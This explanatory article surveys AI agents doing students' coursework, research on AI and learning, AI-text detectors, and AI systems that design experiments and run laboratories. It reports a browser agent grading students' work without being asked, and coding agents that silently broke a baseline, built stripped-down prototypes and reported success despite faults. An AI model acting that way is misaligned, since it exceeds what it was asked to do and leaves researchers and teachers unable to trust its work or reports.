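Teachers noticed that AI agents could do coursework well before most students had heard of them. CVC's *Safeguarding Academic Integrity in the Age of Agentic AI* (2025) warned California's community colleges about three such products by name. The English professor Anna Mills tried one of them, Perplexity's Comet browser, in a free Canvas account without real student data, and reports in *The time to reckon with AI agents in digital learning spaces* that it "jumped right into completing quizzes". The University of Missouri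 System's *AI Agents* describes a demonstration by David Wiley in which OpenAI's agent checked the to-do list in Canvas, took a quiz and wrote a short assignment. *AI Agents* also relays an account of Comet entering Canvas and starting to grade students' work, with written feedback, without being asked.

In early 2026, Advait Paliwal, a 22-year-old entrepreneur, launched Einstein, an agent made specifically for Canvas, according to an Inside Higher Ed article quoted in UCLA Faculty Association's *Straws in the Wind* (2026). Mills said in 404 Media's *What's the Point of School When AI Can Do Your Homework?* that using such an agent was cheating and academic fraud. By August, some US students were giving agents entire online courses and spending the time on their phones or on games, according to a New York Times report cited in *智能体成“逃课神器”？* (2026) by the Chinese technology site IT之家. The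 report gives examples but doesn't estimate how common this is.

Course records provide some harder evidence. WCET, a US association for digital learning in higher education, describes a college where students were finishing exams with fifty short-answer and short-essay questions in about three seconds. Nobody can read fifty questions that fast, let alone copy answers from ChatGPT, so software must have filled in the exam. But checking completion times only catches careless users, because an agent that took forty minutes would look like a student.

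Universities cannot easily block these agents, because the agents use the student's own account and browser. Mills compares blocking them to cybersecurity, a continuing effort that might include rules for labelling bots and ways to tell human activity from AI activity online. In *Responding to the Threat of AI Agents in Pedagogy*, Anthology, which sells course platforms, advises its customers to consider changing how they teach as well.

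Agents may do the most harm on work that hardly counts toward the grade. McMaster University's *Agentic AI* points out that many online quizzes exist to give students practice. A student who leaves these quizzes to an agent can get perfect marks all term and still be unprepared for the supervised exam.

### What happens to learning

The best-known experiment on AI and essay writing is *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025). The researchers randomly assigned 54 people from five universities around Boston to three groups of 18. One group could use only ChatGPT (running GPT-4o), another could use any website except AI tools, and the third had no help. In each of three sessions over four months, participants chose one of three essay topics from the SAT, a US college entrance test, and wrote for 20 minutes while wearing a 32-electrode headset.

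After the first session, the researchers asked everyone to quote a sentence from the essay they had just written. In the ChatGPT group, 15 of 18 had trouble and nobody quoted one correctly, while only two people in each of the other groups had trouble. Connectivity, a measure of how signals from electrodes at different places on the scalp relate, was weakest in the ChatGPT group and strongest in the group without help. For a fourth session, 18 participants returned and switched conditions. Those who had used ChatGPT and now wrote alone had weaker connectivity in two frequency bands, which Kosmyna and colleagues interpret as under-engagement.

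Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) dispute much of this in a comment on the experiment. They calculate that the design needed about 159 participants, and note that some comparisons of essay topics rested on two to four essays per group. The brain results are especially uncertain. The experimenters ran up to 1,000 statistical tests without explaining how they chose them, and they called a connection significant if it was stronger in one group than in another. A group with fewer such connections does not necessarily have less brain activity. The original paper is also inconsistent about which group quoted better in the fourth session.

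The small sample is a weaker objection to the quotation result from the first session, since a difference between 15 of 18 and 2 of 18 is very unlikely to be chance. The meaning of the difference is less clear, because people naturally remember fewer sentences that they didn't compose, and Stanković and colleagues point out that reciting a sentence is not the same as understanding an argument. The experimenters asked participants to summarise their main points, which would have been a better test, but did not report the results. The findings on ownership are also mixed. Half of the ChatGPT group claimed full ownership of their first essay, compared with a third of the search group, but only the ChatGPT group included people who claimed none.

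Later writers have sometimes overstated the experiment. *Prober.ai* cites it for the claim that the effect persisted even when participants were told to use AI as a "thinking partner", but the published protocol has no group that received this instruction.

*The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), from Stanford's AI Hub for Education, reviews research on generative AI and learning. Its collection had reached 1,686 papers by the end of June 2026, but only 52 met its standard for strong evidence of cause and effect. An earlier edition included 20 of these. For the November update, a language model screened 868 newer papers, researchers read the 97 most promising, and 32 met the standard. Most of the collected papers are preprints, the model may have discarded good studies, and most of the new research took place in universities rather than schools.

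In their review, Walker, Fesler and colleagues distinguish using AI to produce work from using it to learn. Students who have AI produce the work often do worse later without it. In one study, Brazilian undergraduates finished a presentation faster with AI but scored lower on a surprise test of the concepts. In another, US college students who used AI mainly to draft their essays wrote better ones while they had access, but lost that advantage on a later essay without AI. The second result is only exploratory because the students chose how to use the tool, and those who had it draft may already have differed from the others.

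Using AI as a study aid has a better but inconsistent record. Some studies in the review found gains on tests taken without AI, a few of which lasted up to a week, while others found no benefit over ordinary materials. None showed whether gains last longer than a week. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, a separate trial by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, studied 2,379 undergraduates at a US university. Access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations between sections of the same course, and activity on the course platform fell by 0.90. The tutor may have drawn students away from exercises that helped them more.

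Other summaries of this research are much more positive. In *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings*, Barshay (2026) reports on an audit of 39 papers that each pooled many studies of AI in education. All 39 reached positive conclusions, and the auditors found serious flaws that peer review had missed. If the underlying studies mostly tested students while they still had the AI, a positive average would be weak evidence of learning.

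### How detectors work and whom they accuse

When readers can't tell whether a student wrote an essay, detection software might. Many detectors use a language model to measure how predictable each word is, and they classify text as probably machine-written if nearly every word was a likely choice. Others are classifiers that developers train on large collections of human and AI text to tell the two apart. Both types give a probability but can't identify a source, as one can in a plagiarism case, so an accused student has no concrete evidence to respond to.

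The number of false accusations depends on how many students cheat as well as on the detector. Suppose 100 of 1,000 essays are ghostwritten and a detector catches 80 of them. If it also flags 1% of the 900 honest essays, the teacher has 89 suspects, of whom 9 are innocent. If it flags 5%, the teacher has 125 suspects, of whom 45 are innocent.

For some writers, early detectors were much worse than that. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Liang and colleagues (2023) ran seven detectors on 91 essays written by people for TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors labelled about 61% of these essays as AI-generated, but they were nearly always right about essays by US eighth-graders. People writing in a second language tend to use common words and simple constructions, and detectors that measure predictability are more likely to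 label such writing as AI-generated.

Detectors have since improved. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, found that Pangram, the commercial detector that Stein used on software documentation, had rates close to zero for both kinds of error on medium and long passages. So the MIT committee's description of detection software as "quite unreliable" is fair to many products but probably too harsh on the best. Even a detector with a low average error rate may make more errors on a particular group of writers, or on text that a student wrote and a model corrected.

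Some services offer to disguise AI-generated text by rewriting it. *Early Prediction of AI-Assisted Cheating Risk in Online Exams Through Learning Analytics* (2026) notes that detectors do worse on manipulated text and are too limited for high-stakes decisions about misconduct. It proposes looking for warning signs in how students use the course platform during the semester. However, its measure of cheating risk is based on behaviour rather than proven cases, so the method could flag honest students with unusual habits.

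Students worry about being falsely accused of cheating. In the UK survey, fear of being accused of cheating was among the most common reasons for using AI less, although fewer students mentioned it than in 2025. At MIT, instructors said policing AI use was harming their relationships with students.

### Scientific manuscripts

Researchers use the same kinds of help, many of them mainly for correction, because they have to publish in English whatever their first language. In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, Kobak and colleagues (2025) tracked word use in over 15 million biomedical abstracts. Some words that language models favour, such as "delves", became far more frequent after ChatGPT appeared than earlier trends predicted. From this excess, they estimated that models had processed at least 13.5% of the abstracts published in 2024.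 The true share could be higher, because a model can process an abstract without adding any of these words. The method also can't distinguish abstracts that a model corrected from those it wrote.

A model without source search can invent references. It produces a reference the way it produces any other text, so it may combine a real author, a plausible title and a real journal into a paper that doesn't exist. Walters and Wilder (2023), in *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, had ChatGPT write short papers on 42 topics and looked up the citations. They found that 55% of the citations from GPT-3.5 and 18% of those from GPT-4 were fabricated. Those models are now old, and a service that takes its references from a database can avoid most inventions. Such a service can still cite a real paper for a claim it doesn't support, which is harder for an editor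 to catch because the paper exists.

Paper mills, which sell authorship of fabricated or mass-produced papers, existed before ChatGPT. Some disguised copied text with software that replaced words with synonyms, which turned "artificial intelligence" into "counterfeit consciousness". Cabanac and colleagues collected such "tortured phrases" in 2021 and used them to find suspect papers. A language model can paraphrase without producing such phrases, and it makes each paper cheaper to produce. Systems that also do the research behind a paper raise different questions, about the results.

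Journals have mostly chosen to require disclosure of AI use rather than prohibit it. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, does not accept AI as an author because it cannot take responsibility for the work. It asks the human authors to state how they used AI and holds them responsible for everything in the paper, including the references. Under such rules, a scientist may be allowed to have a model draft a passage that a student would be punished for submitting. This difference makes sense because a paper is meant to give readers accurate information, whoever composed the sentences, while a course essay is meant to develop and measure the student's ability.

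### Whether assessment should change

The case against writing services rests on the use of essays to assess students. An essay grade is useful if it shows what the student can do. If a model can write a good essay on the same topic and the marker can't tell, the grade may show only that the student had access to the model. Students who do their own work then compete with those who don't, and employers and later teachers learn less from transcripts.

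Scarfe and colleagues (2024) tested whether markers would notice AI-written exam answers in *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system*. They submitted GPT-4's answers to take-home psychology exams at the University of Reading under the names of 33 invented students. The markers, who didn't know about the test, failed to detect 94% of the submissions and graded them on average half a grade boundary higher than real students' work.

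GPT-4 is now several generations old, and the MIT committee says that current systems can give credible answers to almost any written assignment in the university's undergraduate curriculum, including proofs and programs. Kästner (2026), in *How I changed teaching after AI managed to do all my homework*, reports a similar change in one upper-level course on building software around machine learning. GPT-3 could pass the reading quizzes in about 2021 without being given the assigned paper, and five years later agents could do every assignment.

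The usual reply is that assessment should change, because an assignment that software can complete only ever measured understanding indirectly. Much of this has already happened. In the UK survey, 65% of students said assessment had changed significantly in response to AI, and The 74's *The end of homework?* (2026) reports that US teachers are rethinking homework or giving it up. The MIT committee recommends oral exams, portfolios built over a semester, and take-home work followed by a conversation in class. Kästner no longer tests understanding with work done at home, and relies on exams, video demonstrations and conversations with teaching assistants.

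These replacements have drawbacks. Kästner acknowledges that some of the changes go against evidence on good teaching. The MIT committee warns that if in-class tests count for too much, students have less reason to put effort into long projects, and a timed test leaves little room for careful thought. A 50-minute exam can't measure everything that a three-week essay does. Conversations come closer, but they take staff time, and Kästner's course usually has 100 to 170 students.

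AI can take on some of the extra work. In *Test-Driven, AI-Assisted Learning* (2026), weekly closed-book tests replace lectures. One AI agent drafts the study sheets and tests, another criticises them, and the instructor approves everything before students see it, because students would learn any mistake hidden in a proof.

Having AI do the questioning is riskier. *Designing an AI Agent That Does Not Tutor* (2026) describes an agent that asks physics students up to two probing questions about each answer. In trials on simulated students, those who understood the material got full marks, and those who pasted in answers from AI or a textbook usually got 0 or 1 out of 6. But in two runs, students who pasted in answers got 3, the same score as a simulated student who started with the right answer and abandoned it under questioning. The platform's review feature rated every simulated cheater as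 honest. A separate review of the transcripts against explicit criteria distinguished the honest students from those relaying someone else's answers. Real students could be harder to judge because they may be nervous or may have practised against the agent.

For most courses, supervising a few assessments well and leaving the rest as practice would probably be enough. That would keep grades meaningful without requiring teachers to investigate every essay. Students could still hand the practice to a model, but the experiments on learning suggest that those who do will often reach the exam with gaps in what they've learned.

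## Designing experiments with a model and scientific tools

An experimental design is a plan for finding out whether a claim is true. It starts with a testable hypothesis, one that some possible result would count against. It names the variable the experimenter changes and the one they measure. It also includes controls, which are conditions that stay the same throughout and usually a comparison group that doesn't get the treatment. Finally, it sets the sample size, gives a procedure that someone else could follow, and states in advance how the result will be interpreted.

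Any current model can write a plan with all of these headings, but the plan may not answer the question. Suppose someone asks a model for a plan to test whether sugar makes cut tulips last longer. The plan is to put ten tulips in a vase with a teaspoon of sugar, keep the vase out of the sun, change the water every two days and note when each flower drops its petals. Someone following this plan would conclude that sugar works if the flowers lasted nine days on average and the florist had said to expect seven.

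This protocol is plausible and easy to follow, but it has no control group in plain water, so it can't show how long these tulips would have lasted in that room without sugar. Each flower also needs its own vase, because anything peculiar to a shared vase, such as a dirty rim, affects all ten flowers in it. Which flowers get sugar should be decided at random.

The sample size depends on how much the tulips' lifespans vary. A common rule of thumb is 16σ²/δ² tulips per group, where σ is the standard deviation of lifespan and δ is the smallest difference worth detecting. This gives about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size at the usual 5% significance level. If σ is 1.5 days, detecting a two-day difference takes 9 tulips per group, but a one-day difference takes 36. With ten per group, the experiment could easily miss an extra day of life, so a negative result wouldn't show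 that sugar has no effect.

### What tools add

A model without tools has to guess σ, the amount that tulips vary. With a literature search, it can look up how much they varied in earlier studies and whether someone has already run the experiment. It can use a database to find which varieties last longest and a calculator to work out the sample size. The model can also simulate a few thousand batches of tulips to see how often the planned analysis would find a real effect. But if the model leaves out the plain-water control group, none of these tools will add it, and the model will calculate the sample size for the wrong experiment.

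ChemCrow, the best-known early system of this kind, was described by Bran, Cox and colleagues (2023) in *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools*. They connected GPT-4 to 18 tools because the model was unreliable at exact work, such as multiplying two five-digit numbers or converting a chemical's systematic name into its structure. The general tools searched the web and scientific papers, ran Python code, and passed questions to the user. Others looked up a molecule's structure, weight, price or patents, compared it with similar molecules, or checked it for hazards. The reaction tools predicted what a set of ingredients would produce and planned how to make a chosen molecule.

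ChemCrow used an early form of the agent loop, written in ordinary text. Under the heading "Thought", the model reasoned about the state of the task and what to do next. Under "Action" and "Action Input", it named a tool and its input. The program then paused the model, ran the tool and added the result under "Observation", and the model returned to "Thought". When a user asked for an insect repellent, the model chose DEET, looked up its structure, planned a synthesis and sent the plan to a robotic platform at IBM.

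In another trial, the researchers had ChemCrow train a small statistical model on data about light-absorbing molecules and propose one that would absorb light at 369 nanometres. Chemists made the molecule and found that it absorbed at 336 nanometres. Bran and colleagues fairly count this as the discovery of a new molecule with approximately the desired property. But they tested only one candidate and had nothing to compare it to, so the result can't show that ChemCrow's choice was better than a chemist's or a random pick from the same collection.

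### When the graders disagree

Bran and colleagues also compared ChemCrow with GPT-4 alone. Expert chemists graded both on the correctness of the chemistry, the quality of the reasoning and how fully they completed the task. The chemists strongly preferred ChemCrow, especially on harder tasks. GPT-4 did better only on easy ones, such as a synthesis of paracetamol, which it could largely reproduce from its training data.

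The researchers then had GPT-4 grade the same answers in the role of a teacher. Unlike the chemists, it rated plain GPT-4 above ChemCrow on average, typically because plain GPT-4's answers were fluent and looked complete. The chemists found factual errors in those answers that the GPT-4 grader missed.

The two sets of grades are not strictly comparable, because the model grader's instructions covered only whether an answer addressed the task and whether the overall reasoning was right. The researchers also acknowledge possible bias in their choice of tasks, and current models have far more chemistry knowledge than GPT-4 had. The mistake still matters because the tulip plan without a control reads just as well as one with a control, so a grader that rewards completeness would pass both.

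### From chemistry tools to co-scientists

Later systems have many more tools. Biomni, which Huang and colleagues at Stanford released in 2025, covers biomedicine with about 150 specialised tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases. Its developers had a model search through papers from 25 fields to find out which tools biologists use. Biomni writes programs that combine these tools, so it doesn't have to call them one at a time. It can, for example, rank genes that might cause a disease or write a protocol for copying a piece of DNA.

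Google's AI co-scientist, now called Co-Scientist, started by proposing what to test. (Coscientist, without the hyphen, is an unrelated 2023 system for operating laboratories.) According to Google DeepMind (2026), Co-Scientist consists of several agents built on Gemini that generate, debate and develop hypotheses. Researchers can use it through an experimental tool called Hypothesis Generation.

Google Cloud's *Accelerating scientific breakthroughs with AI* (2026) describes a test on acute myeloid leukemia, a blood cancer. Co-Scientist proposed drugs already approved for other diseases that might also work against this one, and wrote each proposal like a grant application. Oncologists chose which proposals to test, and laboratory experiments confirmed the predictions. The oncologists deserve part of the credit, since nobody knows how the rejected proposals would have done. The tests were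 also done in vitro, outside a living body, and many drugs that work in vitro fail in patients.

In May 2026, *Nature* published the Co-Scientist research alongside research on Robin, a similar system from the nonprofit FutureHouse (Nature Asia, 2026). Robin found a possible treatment for the dry form of age-related macular degeneration, an eye disease that often leads to blindness. Blekhman says in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* that both systems read, refined hypotheses and interpreted data in hours, work that would typically take a research team weeks or months.

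By August, DeepMind had extended Co-Scientist to plan experiments, operate laboratory equipment and write papers, according to Le Fil IA's *L'IA co-chercheuse de Google DeepMind planifie désormais des expériences* (2026). DeepMind reported experimentally confirmed results in three disciplines, including a new AI architecture for medical use that the system developed on its own.

Roberts, Abrams and colleagues (2026), in *An open agentic AI co-scientist for clinical and biomedical discovery*, evaluated the open-source system OpenScientist on five biomedical case studies. In one, OpenScientist built a model that predicted survival from proteins in the blood. The researchers checked the predictions on a group of patients whose data they had kept hidden, which is a sound test because the model could not have been fitted to those data.

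### A benchmark for designs

Developers choose which successes to publish, so these cases don't show how often the systems fail. A benchmark is more useful for that. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM design high-quality experiments?*, released one called SCOPE in August. They gave models the problem, related work and proposed method from each of 300 machine-learning papers, but not the experiments, which the models had to design.

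Each plan could earn up to 30 points, half for planning and half for configuration. Planning covered the main experiments, further analyses, and ablations, which remove one component of a method to see what it contributes. Configuration covered datasets, measures of success, and baselines, the existing methods used for comparison. A fatal flaw, such as an invented dataset, reduced the score for that part to zero.

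| Model | Planning (of 15) | Configuration (of 15) | Total | Total with web search | Total with staged workflow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 11.80 | 6.82 | 18.62 | 18.38 | 19.68 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.43 | 6.78 | 18.22 | 16.77 | 20.47 |
| Kimi-K2 | 9.93 | 5.69 | 15.62 | 15.60 | not tested |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 8.21 | 5.71 | 13.92 | 13.76 | 17.98 |
| Qwen3-Max | 7.80 | 5.25 | 13.05 | 12.88 | 14.86 |
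| Gemini 3 Pro | 7.18 | 5.48 | 12.65 | 12.66 | 14.42 |
| Grok-4 | 7.30 | 5.25 | 12.55 | 13.12 | 16.79 |

Every model was better at deciding which experiments to run than at choosing what to run them on. Web search made little difference to most models but made GPT-5.2 worse, mainly at planning. With search, the share of DeepSeek-V3.2's work with a fatal flaw rose from 7.67% to 14%. Liu and colleagues suggest that unfiltered search results disrupted the models' reasoning.

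Their remedy was a staged workflow in which the model first chooses the data and baselines and then plans the experiments, with separate tools and a checklist for each stage. It raised the scores of all six models they tested. With it, GPT-5.2 scored 2.25 points higher than it did without search. Some of the weakness therefore came from how people were using the models.

The configuration scores may be too harsh. The judge compared each plan with the original paper's design, so a model could have lost points for picking a different but equally suitable dataset. The judge, GPT-5.2, also graded its own plans along with those of the other models. Given the ChemCrow results, expert grades of the same plans would be a useful check.

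OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have released stronger models since those in the table, and the published scores don't cover them. I would treat 18 out of 30 as a record of what models could do around the start of 2026, and I expect current ones to do better.

### Four attempts at a paper

Some faults in a design appear only when someone runs the experiment. In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) tried to get AI to produce machine-learning papers from start to finish with little human help. Six agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro handled the ideas, hypotheses, plans and evaluation. Claude Code, using Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4, wrote and ran the programs. People helped choose four ideas to pursue, three of which failed.

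The first was about cooperating with unfamiliar partners in Hanabi, a card game that depends on hints. It never reached a real test. In two runs, the coding model wrote stripped-down prototypes, one of which it described as a "quick and safe MVP-skeleton". It also kept returning to an abandoned version of the game software, even after instructions to use another.

The second idea was a program that plans by searching through possible futures in a world where actions have partly random results. Training completed less than 1% of the required steps in an hour, so Claude Code replaced the search with a simpler method. The design had a worse problem, which was that the test could show little difference between the new method and the baseline. It was a simple game about crossing a frozen lake without falling in, and both methods almost never fell in.

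In the third attempt, the baseline was broken. The experiment was meant to test training a program on the features a vision model extracts from an image instead of on the raw pixels. The baseline was Dreamer, an established system that learns by acting and observing the results, but the plan called for training it on fixed recordings. While rebuilding Dreamer, the coding agent also replaced its rewards with zeros. The baseline performed 95% below its established level, so beating it would not have shown that the idea worked.

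The fourth idea was a way to detect jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. The detector sampled several answers to the same prompt and measured how much they differed in meaning, on the theory that a jailbreak would produce inconsistent answers. It missed between 85% and 98% of harmful prompts, but the project succeeded after one of the agents changed the question to why the method failed. The main reason was that well-trained models refuse harmful prompts in almost the same words every time, so the detector classified those prompts as harmless.

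The resulting paper was one of 48 accepted from 254 submissions to Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required AI systems as first authors. But people had picked this idea because it looked feasible, caught faulty outputs and statistically insignificant results that the agents had missed, and toned down the claims in the draft.

Four ideas are too few to show how often such failures happen, and the models date from 2025. Co-Scientist developed a medical AI architecture, which is the same general kind of project that this pipeline failed at, so the paper's title is probably out of date for computational research. But the faults are still worth looking for in a newer system's work. A test that is too easy or a baseline that doesn't work can produce a convincing graph, and Trehan and Chopra found that their agents tended to report success despite such faults.

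### Cheap designs and slow tests

If models can produce good designs in minutes, testing may become the slowest part of research. Suppose a biology project takes ten weeks, two to design and eight to run. If AI cut the design time to nothing, the laboratory could finish only 25% more projects a year. In a field where design takes eight weeks and testing takes two, the same change would allow five times as many.

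Fields differ greatly in how easily a proposed solution can be tested. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, notes that checking a candidate solution in mathematics costs almost nothing, so a system can generate and score huge numbers of them. A biomedical test is slow and expensive, and may answer only part of the question. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) therefore predicts that the formal and theoretical disciplines will speed up first. Automation helps in some laboratories, but Stanford data scientist James Zou told Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, that it mostly works for some chemistry experiments and gets much harder with animals.

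The weak point in this argument is the assumption that all designs are equally good. If one experiment in ten now leads to a discovery and better designs raised that to one in five, the laboratory would double its discoveries without running more experiments. How much AI speeds up experimental science therefore depends on whether it improves the designs that get tested as well as adding to the number waiting.

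The best data so far come from *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. It draws on 15 million Gemini interactions, an inventory of over 2,600 specialised AI models, and a survey of 637 scientists in the US and UK. The scientists reported saving nearly seven hours a week with AI, and 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research in the past two years. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown.

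Of those who save time with AI, 46% spend more than a quarter of it verifying the output. Someone who saves seven hours and spends two of them checking still saves five. But checking can take much longer in a laboratory, where the only way to verify a prediction may be to run the experiment. Ai2's *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, based on interviews with 17 scientists, gives other examples of what needs checking, such as whether a literature review overlooked conflicting evidence.

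A survey can show what scientists believe about their own work and how their answers differ between fields, but without a control group it can't show that AI caused the backlog. A laboratory's queue might also grow because it lost a technician or some of its funding. The estimate of seven hours relies on respondents' own sense of how long the work would have taken without AI, and the online panels used for recruitment may have attracted more frequent AI users. Codreanu also told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that the study did not assess the quality of the hypotheses, so it can't distinguish a backlog of excellent ideas from one of mediocre ones. A stronger study would give AI access to some laboratories at random and count how many hypotheses each group tested and confirmed.

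Usage records avoid the problem of memory, but not the other problems. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed over half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists who use ChatGPT. Reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's use. Scientists exploring research directions often asked the model to propose what to investigate. When developing a specific question, they usually supplied the idea themselves and asked the model to refine or evaluate it.

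The kinds of questions the model tends to suggest are therefore important. Nearly half of the scientists in Codreanu's survey said AI encouraged safer, more incremental projects in their own work, even though most also said it broadened research agendas. A laboratory that can run ten experiments a year can now choose from a much longer list of ideas, and the safe ones will usually be the easiest to justify.

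## Running experiments: laboratories that a model can operate

*Autonomous chemical research with large language models* (2023) describes Coscientist, a system in which Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University connected GPT-4 to laboratory equipment. The model had commands for searching the web, running Python code, searching instrument manuals and running an experiment. The first tasks were simple, such as colouring every other line of a plate, a plastic tray with a grid of small wells. The model wrote code that made a robot put dye in the right wells. In another task, it had to work out from light measurements which colours were in which wells, and it succeeded after a hint about how colours absorb light.

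In the main test, Coscientist had to carry out two standard reactions that join carbon atoms. It looked up suitable conditions, chose from the chemicals on hand, calculated the volumes and wrote the robot's instructions. It got the name of one heating command wrong, then consulted the manual and corrected the mistake. Chemical analysis found the expected product of both reactions. A person had to carry the plates between instruments, but nobody made any decisions for the model.

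### From a protocol to a measurement

Suppose a scientist asks a model to check how well an instrument measures a dye. The model designs a dilution series, in which each well contains half as much dye as the one before. It writes a protocol to take 100 microlitres from the first well, add them to 100 microlitres of water in the second, mix, and repeat along the row.

Software turns this protocol into machine instructions, which must specify details that a person would handle without thinking, such as how far above the bottom of the well to hold the pipette tip. Other software then checks that the laboratory has enough tips and dye, and that the robot can reach everything. The robot moves the liquid, and a plate reader shines light through each well and records how much the dye absorbs. Comparing these readings with those from wells of known concentration gives the concentrations in the rest.

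In a closed loop, the numbers go back to the model, which uses them to design the next experiment. The model might detect that the dilution is uneven and repeat the series with more mixing. It usually receives only the numbers and error messages, so it can easily mistake the effect of a badly placed pipette tip for a property of the dye.

### Automation and autonomy

A laboratory is automated if machines follow a fixed script, and autonomous if the model chooses the next experiment. Either can exist without the other. A hospital machine that runs thousands of blood tests a day is highly automated but does not choose which tests to run. A model that uses yesterday's results to select ten mixtures for a technician to prepare by hand makes a laboratory autonomous without any robots. Statistical programs were already choosing experiments in materials laboratories by 2020, before current language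 models existed.

Companies sometimes use the word "autonomous" more loosely. Ginkgo Bioworks' *What is an autonomous lab?* proposes six levels of autonomy, inspired by those for self-driving cars. At the higher levels, a scientist could tell the laboratory to "measure how this enzyme behaves across these conditions" instead of specifying each movement of a pipette. That would save a lot of work, but the scientist could still be the one choosing every experiment.

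*Agentic AI Bot Helps Scientists Speak to Robots, Speed up Experiments* (PNNL, 2026) describes AutoLabs, which translates experimental goals into instructions for the robots at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. R&D World reports that the final version always loaded its instructions successfully for four of five test experiments, but that the robot could fully carry out only two of the five. A machine may therefore accept instructions that it cannot fully carry out.

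A cloud laboratory is an automated laboratory that runs experiments people order remotely through software. A model can use one much as it uses a calendar. But sharing the laboratory with other customers can affect an experiment. At Ginkgo's cloud laboratory in Boston, samples meant to incubate for 20 hours sometimes stayed in for up to 30 when the machines were busy.

### GPT-5 and Ginkgo's cloud laboratory

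*Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, by Smith, Wong and colleagues, describes a six-month project in which GPT-5 designed experiments for an autonomous laboratory to make cell-free protein synthesis cheaper. This method produces proteins in lysate, the contents of broken-up bacteria, instead of in living cells. Scientists add DNA that encodes the protein they want, along with salts, energy sources and chemical building blocks. Finding a good recipe is hard because the best amount of one ingredient often depends on the amounts of the others.

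The test protein was superfolder green fluorescent protein (sfGFP), a reporter protein, meaning that its signal is easy to measure. Wells containing more of it glowed brighter, so the laboratory could compare thousands of mixtures without purifying the protein.

GPT-5 designed 384-well plates. Each plate held four copies of each of 78 mixtures, along with controls and samples with known amounts of sfGFP. The model wrote each design as a structured file, and validation software checked the layout, the controls, the volumes and whether the ingredients were available. Some designs failed these checks, so the team generated twice as many as it needed. Ginkgo's software turned the approved files into instructions for the robots, and the measurements went back to GPT-5.

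OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) says that the system tested more than 36,000 mixtures on 580 plates over six rounds. In the paper, those totals cover the whole project, but the six rounds account for 29,527 mixtures on 480 plates.

The best recipe made sfGFP for $422 a gram, 40% less than the $698 baseline, a recipe that Olsen and colleagues published in 2025. It also yielded 27% more protein per litre, 3.04 grams compared with 2.39. Five other recipes in the paper cost between $425 and $470 a gram, so the improvement doesn't depend on one lucky measurement.

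Just two of the 480 plates had fundamental design flaws, which the team found only after running the plates. In one, GPT-5 changed a fixed volume to make room for other ingredients, which made the total too large. In the other, a unit conversion error left every well with only glucose and ribose, and the wells produced no protein. The robots had followed both designs as written.

### How much credit the model deserves

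People changed several things during the project, some of them at the same time.

| Round | Plates | What people changed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 146 | Adjusted stock solutions after copies of the same mixture gave very different results |
| 1 | 32 | Gave GPT-5 the results of round 0 |
| 2 | 64 | Began adding ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested |
| 3 | 48 | Used a new DNA template and better lysate, and gave GPT-5 web access, data analysis tools, fuller records and the Olsen paper |
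| 4 | 62 | No major change |
| 5 | 128 | Chose designs by grading GPT-5's reasoning against experts' criteria |

Performance jumped in round 3, when the DNA, the lysate, the model's tools and the information available to it all changed at once. Any of these changes could have helped, and the study can't separate their effects.

The comparison with Olsen's recipe has a similar problem, because Smith and colleagues used the published figures for that recipe and did not report running it with their own lysate and DNA. If the new lysate was better, it might have improved the results of Olsen's recipe too. The headline yields also come from small tubes that people handled manually. In the 384-well plates that the robots used, the cheapest recipe made only 0.29 grams per litre, compared with roughly 0.25 for the baseline.

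The cost per gram is the cost of a litre of the mixture divided by the grams of protein it produces, which for the baseline is $1,676 divided by 2.4. The new recipe's figures imply a cost of about $1,283 a litre, $393 less than the baseline. If the paper's reagent costs of $60 and $26 a gram apply to the same two recipes, cheaper reagents account for only about $65 of this saving. The other $328 or so comes from using less lysate and DNA. The study's standard procedure set both amounts, at 25% lysate and 5 nanomolar DNA, compared with 30% and 8.7 nanomolar in the baseline. The model therefore doesn't seem to have discovered most of the saving per litre, although its choice of other ingredients may have helped keep the yield high with less lysate and DNA.

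GPT-5's laboratory notes provide better evidence of its contribution. In *Scientists in 'autonomous laboratories' are starting to outsource work to robots* (Riddle, 2026), Ginkgo co-founder Reshma Shetty describes first seeing such an entry as "the really wild moment". In the notes, GPT-5 suggested ribose and nucleotide monophosphates, a cheap form of the building blocks of RNA, before anyone gave it the Olsen paper, which relied on both. That paper appeared only six days before GPT-5's release, so the model is very unlikely to have learned the answer from it in training. But researchers had already been using nucleotide monophosphates to cut costs since about 2005.

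The study shows that GPT-5 could direct a large search competently, with few wasted plates, but not that it searched better than a statistical program or a team of biochemists would have with the same robots. Testing that would require giving each the same number of plates, the same lysate and the same DNA. The recipes may be less useful for other proteins. When the team tried one recipe on twelve others, a standard laboratory test detected six of them and a more sensitive test detected nine.

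### AutoDNA

Ginkgo's employees wrote all the robot protocols themselves, and GPT-5 chose only what went into the wells. AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, gives its models more control over the machines. *Nature* published the AutoDNA study on 4 November 2026. *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version in detail.

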